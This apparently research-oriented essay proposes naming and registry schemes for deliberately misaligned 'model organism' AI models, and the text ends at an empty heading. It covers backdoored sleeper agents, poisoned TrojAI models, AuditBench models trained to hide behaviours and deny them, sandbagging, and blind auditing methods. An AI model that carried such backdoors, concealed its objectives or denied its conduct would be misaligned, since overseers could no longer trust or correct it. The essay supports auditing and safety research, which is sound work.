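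## How misaligned AI models are named and identified today

Nobody assigns official names to misaligned AI models. The researchers who train one choose a label for their paper and a name for the download page, and the two can differ. A content hash would identify each released file exactly, but papers seldom refer to models by hash, and one model can exist as several files with different hashes.

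### The specimens

Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early example. It describes backdoored language models, which behave normally until a particular cue appears in the input.

Other models show emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. They published the models, which other researchers have reused along with the training data.

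Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that exploited flaws in how it was scored and had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later released an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights.

The largest of these sets is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the team combined two ways of training in a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The team knows which behaviour each model has, so auditors can use the set to compare methods of finding hidden behaviour.

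Smaller research projects also publish misaligned models, often many at a time. *Graft organisms* is one download page with models from two families in separate folders, so its name refers to a collection rather than a single model. *sdf_can_detangle_em* is also a collection, and its makers warn that some of its models are intentionally misaligned and should not be deployed.

### What the labels contain

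Most of these specimens are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models. A model's address there consists of an account name and the name of a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of changes. One AuditBench repository is auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*. The name includes the base model's family and size, the kind of training data (synthetic documents) and the behaviour (growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on), but not the version of Llama.

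Some researchers put more detail in a model's name. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the Hugging Face names of many fine-tuned models, not all of them misaligned. One name begins `AlignmentResearch/obfuscation-atlas-gemma-3-12b-it-kl0.0001-det1-seed1`. It includes the exact base model, two training settings and the random seed, a number that fixes random parts of training such as the order of the examples. Other names in the list are much less informative, such as `exiort/model` and a random code of 32 letters and digits.

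Labels in papers can be much shorter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the three models published by Turner and colleagues and calls them medical, financial and sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) calls its models medical, finance and sports. Haseeb and Tahir trained these new models on Turner and colleagues' data, but started from a base model with 3 billion weights, whereas the three published models have a base with 14 billion.

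| Label | Base model | Training data | Behaviour | Maker | Seed | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep` | Family and size | Kind of data | Yes | Account name | No | No |
| *introspection-auditing/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* (2026) | Yes | Kind of data | Yes | Account name | No | No |
| `obfuscation-atlas-gemma-3-12b-it-kl0.0001-det1-seed1`, and so on | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Account name | Yes | No |
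| *Graft organisms* | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Medical", in two papers of 2026 | No | Subject only | No | No | No | No |

Both papers describe their models in more detail than the labels do. Haseeb and Tahir give the base model, the source of the data and many training settings, but their description of the training doesn't include a random seed. Sheshadri and colleagues' main account of their training is also detailed but has no seed. A reader of either paper will know roughly what its models are. Confusion is more likely in a third paper that compares results on "the medical model" from both.

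That confusion could matter, because the effect depends on the base model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a finding by Schreiber and Goldstein that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. Retraining on the same base can reproduce it more closely. The paper reports retraining all three published specimens with the published recipe and measuring how far training moved each model towards misaligned answers. The published medical model scored 119.9 and the retrained one 120.8, and the other two pairs were even closer. Someone who mixed up the two medical models would get nearly the same result on this measure, but they are still different models and could differ more on another test.

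### Which models are in AuditBench

The name AuditBench has the same weakness as the label "medical", although its makers documented their work well. The paper counts 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 × 2). *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, a post by someone who reused the set, counts 84 (14 × 2 × 3) because it includes the models with no training against confession. Both counts are correct, since the makers also released these models from the earlier stage of training. The repository for increasing enthusiasm appears to hold one of them, because its name doesn't mention the second stage.

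The makers have listed 154 models on their Hugging Face account, auditing-agents. Some are examples of "research sandbagging", which isn't one of the paper's 14 behaviours. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.) Many names contain `then_redteam_low`, which refers to the training against confession but doesn't show which of the paper's two methods the team used.

The base model is uncertain too. All 56 models in the main set are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the makers repeated the set on a second base. Sheshadri and colleagues called this second base Qwen3-32B in their announcement of 10 March 2026, and the repositories have `qwen_32b` in their names, but the paper gives it as Qwen 3 14B. Most likely the makers trained both, in which case "the AuditBench Qwen model for flattery" could mean either. *Graft organisms* also has a folder called `auditbench-7b`, which contains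 models based on a third family, OLMo-3.

The announcement and the paper also differ on how often an auditing program with only ordinary chat access found the hidden behaviour. The announcement gives about 37 per cent of runs, and the paper gives 35.5 per cent. This small difference may have come from repeating the runs, but the name AuditBench has no version number, so a reader can't rule out a change in the models.

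Asking a specimen for its name doesn't help, because the makers trained all the models to play the same fictional assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research. One Hugging Face model with `prism4` in its name, the second in the table, has the same base, kind of training data and behaviour as an AuditBench specimen. A company's page about it is dated 15 January 2026, before the AuditBench paper came out, and lists its developer and training details as "More Information Needed". The model could be an AuditBench model, an early version of one, or somebody else's attempt at a similar model.

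### A behaviour in the name

Most of these models have descriptive labels, as the worm gene *unc-10* does. Brenner chose his worms' names after watching them crawl, but a model's label usually describes the behaviour its makers tried to train into it.

In an automated test by Sheshadri and colleagues, all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later applied a stricter test to 13 of the smaller Qwen versions from AuditBench, with two conditions set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, by at least 20 percentage points even at the low end of the margin of error. Seven of the 13 passed.

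The six labels may still be right. AuditBench includes subtle behaviours on purpose, and a model that makes a biased remark one time in three could be a good specimen. The two groups also tested different base models. But someone who downloads a model labelled "flattery" and finds no flattery can't tell from the label whether the auditing method failed or the specimen is weak.

Putting a misalignment rate in a model's label wouldn't establish how misaligned the model is, because the rate depends on the prompts and on how researchers count the answers. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time on one set of 168 prompts and 38.9 per cent on another set of nine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports rates of 45, 50 and 58 per cent for the same 700 answers, depending on whether the researchers averaged by prompt and whether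 they counted answers close to the subject of the training.

Specimens can also have faults that nobody trained into them. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults Llama already had, so an auditor may find a real fault that isn't the one on the label. Mouse geneticists have the same difficulty when the strain background has mutations of its own.

### Repository names, commits and hashes

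A Hugging Face address is unique, but the files behind it can change. In auditing-agents' repository for increasing enthusiasm, the site listed the last change to the description as about a month old and the last change to the weights as four days old. Both changes had the note "Upload model". The makers had probably replaced the weights and kept the name. If so, people who downloaded the model before and after the replacement would have different weights but cite the same address.

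Readers can tell the two apart using the site's record of changes. Each saved change to a repository, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier, usually shortened to the first seven characters. The latest commit in this repository was 19271f7. A paper that gives both the address and the commit identifies the exact files, even if the repository later changes. With only the address, a reader normally gets the latest version.

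A commit identifier depends on the repository's full contents, the author, the time and the previous commit. Correcting a typo in the description therefore produces a new identifier even though the model hasn't changed. If two people upload the same weights to separate accounts, the commit identifiers will also differ.

A content hash is a short string computed from the contents of a single file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. Identical files have the same hash, whatever their names or origins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found the same ten files, with 7,000 answers in all, in the folders of two of its own experiments, and used hashes to confirm that the copies were identical. Without this check, it might have counted the same answers twice.

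Owners can also get a DOI for a repository, a permanent code like those publishers give to journal articles. A DOI is useful for citing a model in a reference list, but it identifies only what the owner registered, so a renamed copy in another account doesn't have it.

None of these codes shows what a model was made from. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, which the owner fills in. When somebody fine-tunes a model that was already fine-tuned, "base model" can mean either the immediate parent or the first ancestor. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, found that a model's technical files have one field for each meaning. They used the first ancestor in their study because tracing every intermediate parent was too complicated.

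Checkpoints make identification more complicated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes saving four during a training run, after 94, 188, 282 and 375 steps. The software added a marker to a model only after the last step, so that nobody could mistake an interrupted run for a finished one. This works within the project, but only for people who know to look for the marker.

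### Adapters, merged weights and quantised copies

Most of the specimens described here are adapters, small files of changes that work only with a base model. The AuditBench adapter for increasing enthusiasm takes up 3.31 gigabytes, whereas Llama's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Adapters are small because of a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large tables. Suppose one table, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67 million numbers. Instead of storing a change to each of them, the researchers train two narrow tables, *B* with 8,192 rows and 64 columns and *A* with 64 rows and 8,192 columns. The fine-tuned table is

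*W′* = *W* + *sBA*,

where *s* is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a table as large as *W*, but *B* and *A* together have only about one million numbers, a sixty-fourth as many.

Someone who wants a complete model can compute *W′* for every table and save the results, which are called merged weights. They behave almost exactly like the base model with its adapter, but comparing the files byte by byte would not show that they are related. Merging also rounds the weights, which can erase small changes. In one common 16-bit format, the next number after 0.5 is about 0.504, so if an adapter moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, the merged file will still store 0.5.

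Quantised copies are rounded much more heavily. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and an 8-bit copy needs about half the memory of a 16-bit one, which makes it cheaper to run. The company's page about the `prism4` model lists an 8-bit version. A strong habit such as constant flattery would probably survive the rounding, but a subtle one might not, and the only way to find out is to test the copy.

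| Copy of one specimen | Same hash as the original adapter file? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, downloaded and renamed | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter, saved in another file format | No | Yes |
| Merged weights in 16 bits | No | Almost |
| The same merged weights, split into more files | No | Almost |
| Merged weights, quantised to 8 bits | No | Probably close, but needs testing |

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but different hashes don't show whether the files hold two forms of one model or two unrelated models, because the hashes look equally dissimilar in both cases.

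Some specimens need more than one adapter. AuditBench trained one adapter for the behaviour and a second against confession, then added the two together. Anthropic did the same with the successive stages of its replication. To repeat this, a reader would need to know exactly what was added. Adding the two finished changes gives *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂, leaving out the strength factors. Adding the narrow tables before multiplying them also produces *B*₁*A*₂ and *B*₂*A*₁, which belong to neither adapter and may make the model behave differently.

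In other cases the order matters. One group of adapters in *sdf_can_detangle_em* works only after the user has merged another adapter into the base model, Qwen3.6-27B. Applying one of the group directly to Qwen3.6-27B would produce a model that the makers never tested. The makers include a file that records each adapter's origin, which should prevent this if people read it. In *Graft organisms*, researchers trained adapters on an early checkpoint of a model, then applied them unchanged to the finished chat version. Each of these adapters has two base models, the one it was trained on and the one it is meant for.

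Even a complete set of weights doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with an added instruction saying they were PRISM-4, and they report that the models trained on synthetic documents show the behaviour when given this prompt. Someone who leaves it out may see less of the behaviour from the same file. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* made an ordinary Qwen model misaligned by altering its internal activity while it ran. This left the weights unchanged, so the misaligned model had the same hash as the normal one.

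### How people name models on Hugging Face

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers on misaligned models identify those models properly, but researchers have studied how people name AI models in general.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and examined 14,296 model names. Model names typically include the design, the size or the training data, whereas names of ordinary software packages, such as `chalk` or `requests`, describe very little. The model names often differed from what users said they wanted. The researchers also built a program that predicts a model's type from its internal structure, with 94 per cent accuracy, and flags names that don't fit. The program would catch a Qwen model labelled as Llama, but it couldn't distinguish a Llama model that flatters users from a disloyal one, because fine-tuning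 normally leaves the structure unchanged.

Ajibode and colleagues collected data on 196,211 language models in March 2024. They excluded 143,184, or 73 per cent, mostly because they couldn't identify the base model. Among the 52,227 they finally studied, they found 148 ways of constructing a name. Only 6.64 per cent of the names included a version. When owners changed a model's weights, 40.87 per cent of the changes appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. The apparent replacement of weights in the AuditBench repository is therefore not unusual.

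Version numbers, where owners used them, gave a rough idea of how much a model had changed but not what had changed. Software developers conventionally raise the first number for a major change and the second for a minor one. In models, a new major version came with about 31 changes on average and a new minor version with about 10, but the kinds of change didn't differ significantly between the two.

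A third of the models had no model card, the page on which an owner describes a model, and only 15.6 per cent had any information about the training data in their repository. These figures are from 2024 and cover every kind of language model, including hobby projects. Safety researchers who publish specimens for others to use probably document them better. The AuditBench release, for example, includes the training data and the program that produced the models.

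A more recent survey suggests that the gaps persist partly because the people who would have to record a model's ancestry are rarely the ones who need it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. The two groups disagreed about where the most important information should go. Publishers thought tools that make releasing a model easier would help most, while users wanted better documentation and a clearer record of what each model depends on.

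### Names of commercial models

Outsiders can't compute a hash for a commercial model if the company keeps the weights private, so they depend on the company's names. Companies often offer two kinds of name. A dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, is supposed to stay the same. An alias, such as `gpt-4o`, points to whichever snapshot the company currently prefers, so researchers who test an alias in March and again in June may be testing different models.

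A name can mislead even without an alias. ITmedia NEWS reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two ordinary Anthropic products, are one model with different safeguards. A reader who doesn't know this may attribute a difference in their behaviour to training. If Fable refuses a request that Mythos accepts, the safeguards are the likelier cause. Separate names are still reasonable because users get different behaviour, but the names don't show that the weights are shared. Neither product was trained to misbehave, but models that were could easily have the same naming problem.

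The other case is the reverse: two checkpoints shared the name Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran both on the same test range, a simulated computer network for measuring hacking ability. According to its reports of April and May 2026, one checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. Someone who cites only "Mythos Preview" could give either figure.

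The figures don't establish that the second checkpoint was better. If the two were equally capable and finished nine of the twenty runs between them, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. To tell whether there was a real difference, the institute would need many more runs, recorded separately for each checkpoint.

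## Which naming features misaligned AI models would need

A brief search found no published scheme for naming individual AI specimens, so the case for each feature below is based mostly on experience with naming genes, alleles and strains. In related work, a US government project numbered more than a thousand AI models, about half of them deliberately poisoned, and several groups have proposed ways to identify models in general.

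### Poisoned models with numbers for names

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the TrojAI project to find hidden backdoors in AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the models. For a practice round, *Round 0 (Dry Run)*, NIST trained 200 models to recognise made-up street signs and poisoned half of the models, so that a trigger in the picture led to a wrong answer. Each model has a folder with a name such as `id-00000000`, and a file in the folder records whether NIST poisoned the model. Anyone who removes that file can give the rest to a colleague as a fair test. The sets of models have descriptive, dated names, such as `image-classification-jun2020`, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

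The numbers worked well for outside researchers. *ParaFuzz* (2023) cites TrojAI models by round and number, and lists each model's design, trigger and attack success rate in a table.

But the numbers are unique only within their own set, which caused trouble when a bug left four "poisoned" models without a trigger. NIST announced the four models' numbers, said that two were in the training set and two in the test set, and told people not to use them. The training set's record, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), lists all four numbers as its own. The test set's record, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), lists two different numbers, `id-00000077` and `id-00000083`. NIST most likely renumbered the test models at some point. Someone who searched the test set for the announced numbers might have found nothing and kept the faulty models.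 The practice round probably has its own `id-00000077`.

### Proposals for models in general

Ajibode and colleagues would like model owners to adopt semantic versioning, the software convention for numbering major and minor changes. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* (*ECMA-427*, 2025) is a standard for citing software packages. Under this standard, a Hugging Face model's address would look like `pkg:huggingface/account/name@version`. The format is uniform, but the account's owner chooses the name inside it. A user complained on GitHub that the Hugging Face form couldn't distinguish between file formats of the same model.

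Other papers have dealt with ancestry. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, keeps a model's identity in a manifest, a small file stored beside the weights. Users reach the model through a separate name, so engineers can put new weights behind an old name and still know which weights are in use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems that hash the training data, code, settings and weights, then combine those hashes into one, so a change to any of the files changes the combined hash. *Model Lake* (2025) proposes managing models and their descriptions together, and warns that an unmanaged collection can become a "model swamp".

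These proposals are sensible for ordinary models, whose makers want users to know what the models do, but the maker of a specimen may need to hide what it does for a while.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

The closest animal equivalent of an AI specimen is a mouse strain that develops a disease. *On model organisms*, a post of June 2026, makes this comparison for the AuditBench and Sleeper Agents models because their makers gave them a behaviour to study it. The base model then corresponds to the strain background, the training intervention to the allele, and the behaviour to the phenotype.

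The allele is the part of genetic naming that fits AI models least well. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice treats the gene's name as the key component and alleles as secondary to it. A gene has a fixed place on a chromosome, but fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model. Two interventions therefore can't be alleles of one gene, and no crossing test can show whether two laboratories altered the same thing.

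Mouse gene traps offer a better pattern. They insert at random, so each can be given a name, such as *Gt(ST629)Byg*, that includes a code for its maker before anyone knows which gene it disrupts. Worm mutations such as *e1506* can also be named before the gene is known.

Training also happens in a particular order, which a list like a genotype doesn't record. A model that learns to flatter users and then learns to deny doing so may differ from one that went through the same two stages in reverse.

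The background matters at least as much as it does in mice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 specimens from two small base models with seven training methods. They made 96 more by distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's answers. They tried several tools for looking inside the models. How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's design and how the team generated the training data. Large differences remained even after the team allowed for how strongly each specimen showed its behaviour. A tool that works on one specimen may therefore fail on another with the same behaviour.

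Interventions have side effects too. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared specimens with their base models and found that most had become worse at following instructions. One AuditBench model based on Qwen used its thinking format correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary Qwen. In a reply, one of AuditBench's makers put this down to a new chat template (the fixed text that separates the user's turns from the model's) that lacked thinking tags, and said that the main results came from the Llama models. Another reply argued that most of the other evidence of damage was weak. Either way, someone who compares a specimen with its base may mistake a side effect for the behaviour the intervention was meant to produce.

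Worm geneticists remove unrelated mutations from a strain by outcrossing it, which nobody can do to a model. The closest substitute is a matched control. *TrojanedCM* (2023), a collection of poisoned models that process program code, provides such controls by fine-tuning the same base models separately on clean and poisoned data.

A name would also need to specify the situation in which the behaviour occurs. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes its model organisms as combinations of a model and a set of tasks, because the team wanted examples of a model reasoning dangerously about something in particular. Under that definition, the weights would be only part of the model organism.

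Unlike a mouse strain's name, a model's name doesn't need a code for everyone who has kept it, because copying a file introduces no mutations.

### Features for the name

A specimen's name should consist of a registered code for its maker and a serial number, like the worm strain name CB1833.

The maker's code is the most useful feature to borrow, because it keeps names unique without central approval and each laboratory has to register only once. The code records who made the model, but it may not show the team's current location or owner, since a team can move or a company can buy it. A Hugging Face account name already serves much of the same purpose. But a laboratory may publish from several accounts, and models that it describes in a paper and never uploads have no account name.

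A serial number takes little effort to assign, and it distinguishes models made from the same recipe, which descriptive labels do worst. Training on the same data with another random seed produces another model, much as one CRISPR target yields the many alleles that Knowlton and Smith describe. Each laboratory should number all its misaligned models in one series, as worm laboratories do. If it restarted the numbering for each behaviour, as mouse laboratories do for each gene, the number would depend on a description that might turn out to be wrong. The main risk is that two team members use the same number for different models, which a shared list prevents if people check it.

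The scheme also needs a rule for when to give a model a new number. The simplest is to do so whenever the values of the weights change. Quantised copies and merged weights would then get new numbers, the latter because merging rounds the weights, but an adapter saved in another file format would keep its number. This is stricter than most readers need, but a looser rule would require somebody to judge whether a change mattered. Makers only have to number models that they release or report results on, so most checkpoints never need a number.

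Genes need a permanent identifier separate from their names because the names change. If a model's name describes nothing, there is no reason to change it, so the same code can serve as both name and identifier, provided that nobody ever reuses it. Someone could still write BRK31 instead of BRK13 without noticing, because both look valid. A check digit would catch most copying errors but make the name slightly longer.

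### Features for the record

**Base model.** Mouse geneticists put the genetic background in the name, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues show why readers of AI papers need to know the base model too. There are few enough base models to list, since Ajibode and colleagues traced their 52,227 models to 299 bases. But a name such as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is long, and a company can update a model without changing its name. The record can hold the exact commit, and an author can put a short form of the base model's name in brackets after the specimen's name, as worm geneticists do when they describe an engineered mutation.

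**Parents.** The mouse form tm1.1 shows a parent, but two laboratories could produce the same name. It also cannot show two parents, and some specimens are the sum of two adapters. A field for the immediate parent or parents is enough, because a reader can trace the ancestry back one generation at a time. Makers have to fill it in when they train the model because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains, training contains random elements, so nobody can work out afterwards how a model was made. In *SLAI T-Rex*, software writes the manifest as soon as each stage finishes, which is probably more dependable than asking a researcher to remember.

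**Behaviour** needs two entries, one for what the makers tried to train in and one for what a test found. The two can easily differ, as the stricter test of the AuditBench models showed. The test entry should include the prompts, the number of answers and the result for the base model or a matched control. If either entry is wrong, the makers can correct it without renaming anything.

**Content hash.** The record should have one for every file. A full hash is too long to use as a name, but an author could add the start of one as a check. The mouse committee does something similar for different versions of a gene's product. In *Mttp_EU553486*, the gene's symbol comes before the underscore and a sequence database's code after it. The short form has to be long enough. If *n* files have hashes with *N* possible shortened forms, the chance that at least two files share one is about

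1 − e^(−*n*²/2*N*).

Seven hexadecimal characters, the length to which Hugging Face shortens its commit hashes, give 16⁷, or about 268 million, possible identifiers. Among 10,000 files, the chance that at least two share an identifier is 17 per cent. With twelve characters, it is less than one in five million.

**Version.** A single specimen doesn't need a version if changed weights always get a new number. Semantic versioning would require makers to decide whether a change was major or minor, which nobody can tell from the weights. Sets of specimens do need versions, because they grow. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports 54 specimens in an earlier abstract and 61 in the later one. A version number alone isn't much use, though. NIST's record for its training set lists fourteen versions, from 1.0.0 to 1.10.2. All have the same date, and most have the description "data update", so a reader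 can't tell when any of the models changed.

**Synonyms.** Researchers will keep using nicknames, and existing papers are full of them. *From archive to resource* (2026), which uses a language model to extract data from old reports, had to map seven spellings of one mouse stock, including "Crl:CD-1(ICR)BR" and "Crl:CD1 (Icr)", to a single name. The same list puts ten spellings under "Wistar Han" rats, some beginning with the code Crl and one with Hsd, so it no longer distinguishes two keepers' animals. A registry of specimens should let one nickname lead to several records, because "medical" already refers to at least two models.

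A naming scheme needs a **withdrawn status**, as the bug in the TrojAI models shows. It adds one field, but it only helps if there is a single record to correct. NIST had an announcement and two data records, which don't agree. A withdrawn specimen should keep its record and hash, particularly if the maker withdrew it because it was dangerous. People who find an old copy can then learn what it is.

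### Blind audits

An auditor who downloads an AuditBench model with "flattery" in its name already knows what to look for, so anyone who wants to run a blind test has to rename the models first. Numbers avoid this problem, but a laboratory should shuffle them before release, because four flattery models trained one after another would otherwise have consecutive numbers. It should also include some clean models, as NIST did, because an auditor who knows that every model has a fault will probably keep looking until they find something.

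The registry can also spoil a test, because an auditor could compute a specimen's hash and look it up. The maker can prevent this by keeping the record private until the audit ends, as mouse geneticists do when they reserve a symbol before publication. If the record is already public, the maker could hand out copies under temporary names, saved in another format so that their hashes differ.

Auditors may want proof that the maker didn't change the answer after the audit began. Before the audit, the maker writes the behaviour and a long random string in a file and publishes the file's hash. When the audit is over, the maker publishes the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches. AuditBench has only fourteen behaviours, so without the random string an auditor could hash each label and see which one matched.

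No naming rule can stop a misaligned model from revealing its hidden behaviour. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 answers from AuditBench's Qwen models and found that 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the invented names in their training documents, although no instruction had mentioned them. In a sample of 300 answers that mentioned these names, 41 per cent had nothing to do with the question, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. Such answers make up roughly 3 per cent of the total, so an auditor who asked a hundred unrelated questions would probably see at least one.

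### Names in later models' training data

AI developers train models on text from the web, which will include papers about specimens and any public registry. A later model could learn from these that a specimen called BRK3 hides its mistakes. If researchers then use that model as an automated auditor, it may recognise the name and repeat the published answer. A model that reads many descriptions of misaligned models could also conceivably imitate them, or act the part when a prompt calls it BRK3. This is speculation. Arcadia Alignment's figures show that specimens repeat names from their own training documents, but not that published names affect anyone else's model.

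An opaque name gives less protection here than in a blind audit, because the papers that explain the name are also on the web. But software can find opaque names, so a developer could search for names in the registered format to keep documents about specimens out of the training data. A descriptive name like "flattery" wouldn't allow this, because nobody could remove every page that contains the word. Temporary names remain the safest choice when the auditor is an AI system. Makers should also leave a specimen's registered name out of the documents they train it on, or the model may reveal the name to the auditor.

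### Five models in three styles

In this invented example, a laboratory called Brackwater fine-tunes a base model, Alder-8B, on examples of an assistant that covers up its mistakes. It repeats the training with a second random seed. Later it trains the first model further to also deny the cover-up. A second laboratory, Tern, makes a quantised copy of Brackwater's first model and then replicates the original work from scratch.

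An intervention has no gene, so the behaviour has to take the gene's place in the name. Here *cov* stands for "cover-up", and *ft* in the mouse-style names stands for "fine-tuned". As before, square brackets stand for superscripts.

| Model | Worm style: strain and genotype | Mouse style | Fly style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specimen | BRK1, *cov(bk1)* | Alder8-*Cov*[ft1Brk]/Brk | *cov*[1] |
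| Second seed | BRK2, *cov(bk2)* | Alder8-*Cov*[ft2Brk]/Brk | *cov*[2] |
| Tern's quantised copy | TRN1, *cov(bk1)* | Alder8-*Cov*[ft1Brk]/BrkTrn | *cov*[1] |
| Further-trained descendant | BRK3, *cov(bk1bk3)* | Alder8-*Cov*[ft1.1Brk]/Brk | *cov*[3] |
| Tern's replication | TRN2, *cov(tn1)* | Alder8-*Cov*[ft1Trn]/Trn | *cov*[2], until a curator notices |

Brackwater and Tern didn't have to consult each other to give every model a different worm-style strain name, but these names show only who made each model. The genotypes show that TRN1 has the same intervention as BRK1 and that BRK3 has that intervention plus a second one. They also list the interventions in order, which matters more for models than for worms. Only *cov* depends on anyone's opinion of the behaviour. If the model turns out to lie about many other things, Brackwater can change *cov* and keep *bk1*.

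The mouse-style names are the most informative. They include the base model, the method and the maker, and ft1.1 clearly comes from ft1. But the quantised copy gets only an extra keeper's code, which an unaltered copy at Tern would also get. All five names would spoil a blind audit, and would become misleading if *Cov* turned out to be the wrong description.

The mouse convention of naming a host strain and then a donor strain, as in B6.129P2, would be worth borrowing for adapters. Some researchers train an adapter on one checkpoint and use it on another, and these checkpoints correspond fairly well to the donor and the host, respectively.

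Fly-style names are the shortest and keep the fewest distinctions. The quantised copy has the same name as the original, the descendant looks unrelated to its parent, and the names don't show who made any of the models. Tern had read only Brackwater's first paper, so it gave its replication what seemed to be the next free number and produced a duplicate name. A curator could fix this afterwards, but there is no curator for AI models.

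None of the styles shows that the original, the second seed and the replication share a recipe. Nor does any of them show that TRN1 is quantised. Both facts belong in the record, which for BRK3 might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Immediate parent | BRK1 |
| First ancestor | Alder-8B, with its commit |
| Training, in order | Cover-up examples, seed 1; then denial examples, seed 7 |
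| Intended behaviour | Covers up its mistakes and denies doing so |
| Measured behaviour | Covered up a planted mistake in 62 of 100 tasks; Alder-8B did so in 4 |
| Conditions | Chat template, opening instruction and the 100 tasks |
| Control | BRK4, which had the same training with honest examples |
| Files | One hash for each format |
| Other names | "Cover-up v2", in Brackwater's first draft |
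| Status | Available |

Brackwater would have to seal the behaviour, training, control and nickname fields during a blind audit. The name could appear in public throughout.

### Would hashes and links be enough?

A researcher who wants to repeat one experiment next month probably needs only a repository address and a commit. These are exact and already exist, and no committee has to maintain them. Any naming scheme for misaligned models should require them.

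They work less well over several years because links break. *Making Models That Matter* (2026) warns people who build computer models of living systems about this, and recommends depositing each model in a repository that gives it a permanent identifier, with the paper and the deposited version linked to each other. That would solve broken links for AI specimens too, and a DOI from Hugging Face is an easy way to begin.

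Neither a link nor a hash connects TRN1 to BRK1, though. If Brackwater found a fault in its training data and withdrew BRK1, someone who had TRN1 would have no way to learn that the fault affected TRN1 too. A file's hash is also impractical to use in conversation, so people would make up nicknames for the models, as they do now.

### Are the categories too unsettled?

AI researchers don't agree on what kinds of specimen there are. *On model organisms* would reserve "model organism" for models produced by realistic training. It would call a model a "knockout" if some training was left out, and a "trait model" or "pathology model" if a behaviour was deliberately added. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* divides specimens into worst-case, natural and constructed. It classes AuditBench as worst-case, while *On model organisms* counts it as a trait model. One commenter on Ward's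 post can't see a clear difference between worst-case and constructed specimens, and another wants a separate class for knockouts, which Ward would count as natural.

This is a good reason to keep such categories out of names, but not to postpone naming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists and philosophers still define "model organism" in different ways and disagree about which species count. Mouse strains have still had workable names for decades, because nobody has to settle these disagreements to number a mutation. BRK1 would be the same specimen under either post's scheme, and its record could list the category from each.

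Waiting would also make a naming scheme harder to introduce. Horvitz and colleagues needed the agreement of only 23 laboratories in 1979. As more misaligned models get improvised labels, there will be more synonyms to collect.

### Would anyone comply?

This is the most serious objection. Rules that depend on authors' care have a discouraging record in biology. Similarly, the TrojAI programme involved the wider research community less than hoped, according to its final report, despite having public models and a public leaderboard.

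However, *ParaFuzz* did use TrojAI's numbers, presumably because the models came with them. Users of a specimen don't need to look up a rule if the name is already on the folder they download. The effort then falls on the people who release specimens, who are fewer and have a reason to want their work cited correctly. The experience with RRIDs supports this, since personal help from journal staff worked far better than letters. A conference or journal could add a table with a space for each specimen's name, base model and hash, like the one *Cell* introduced for materials.

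Companies that keep specimens private are a harder case, because they may not want to reveal that a specimen exists and a registry can't make them. They could still register a code and number their models internally, which would take little effort and make later publication easier.

### A minimal registry

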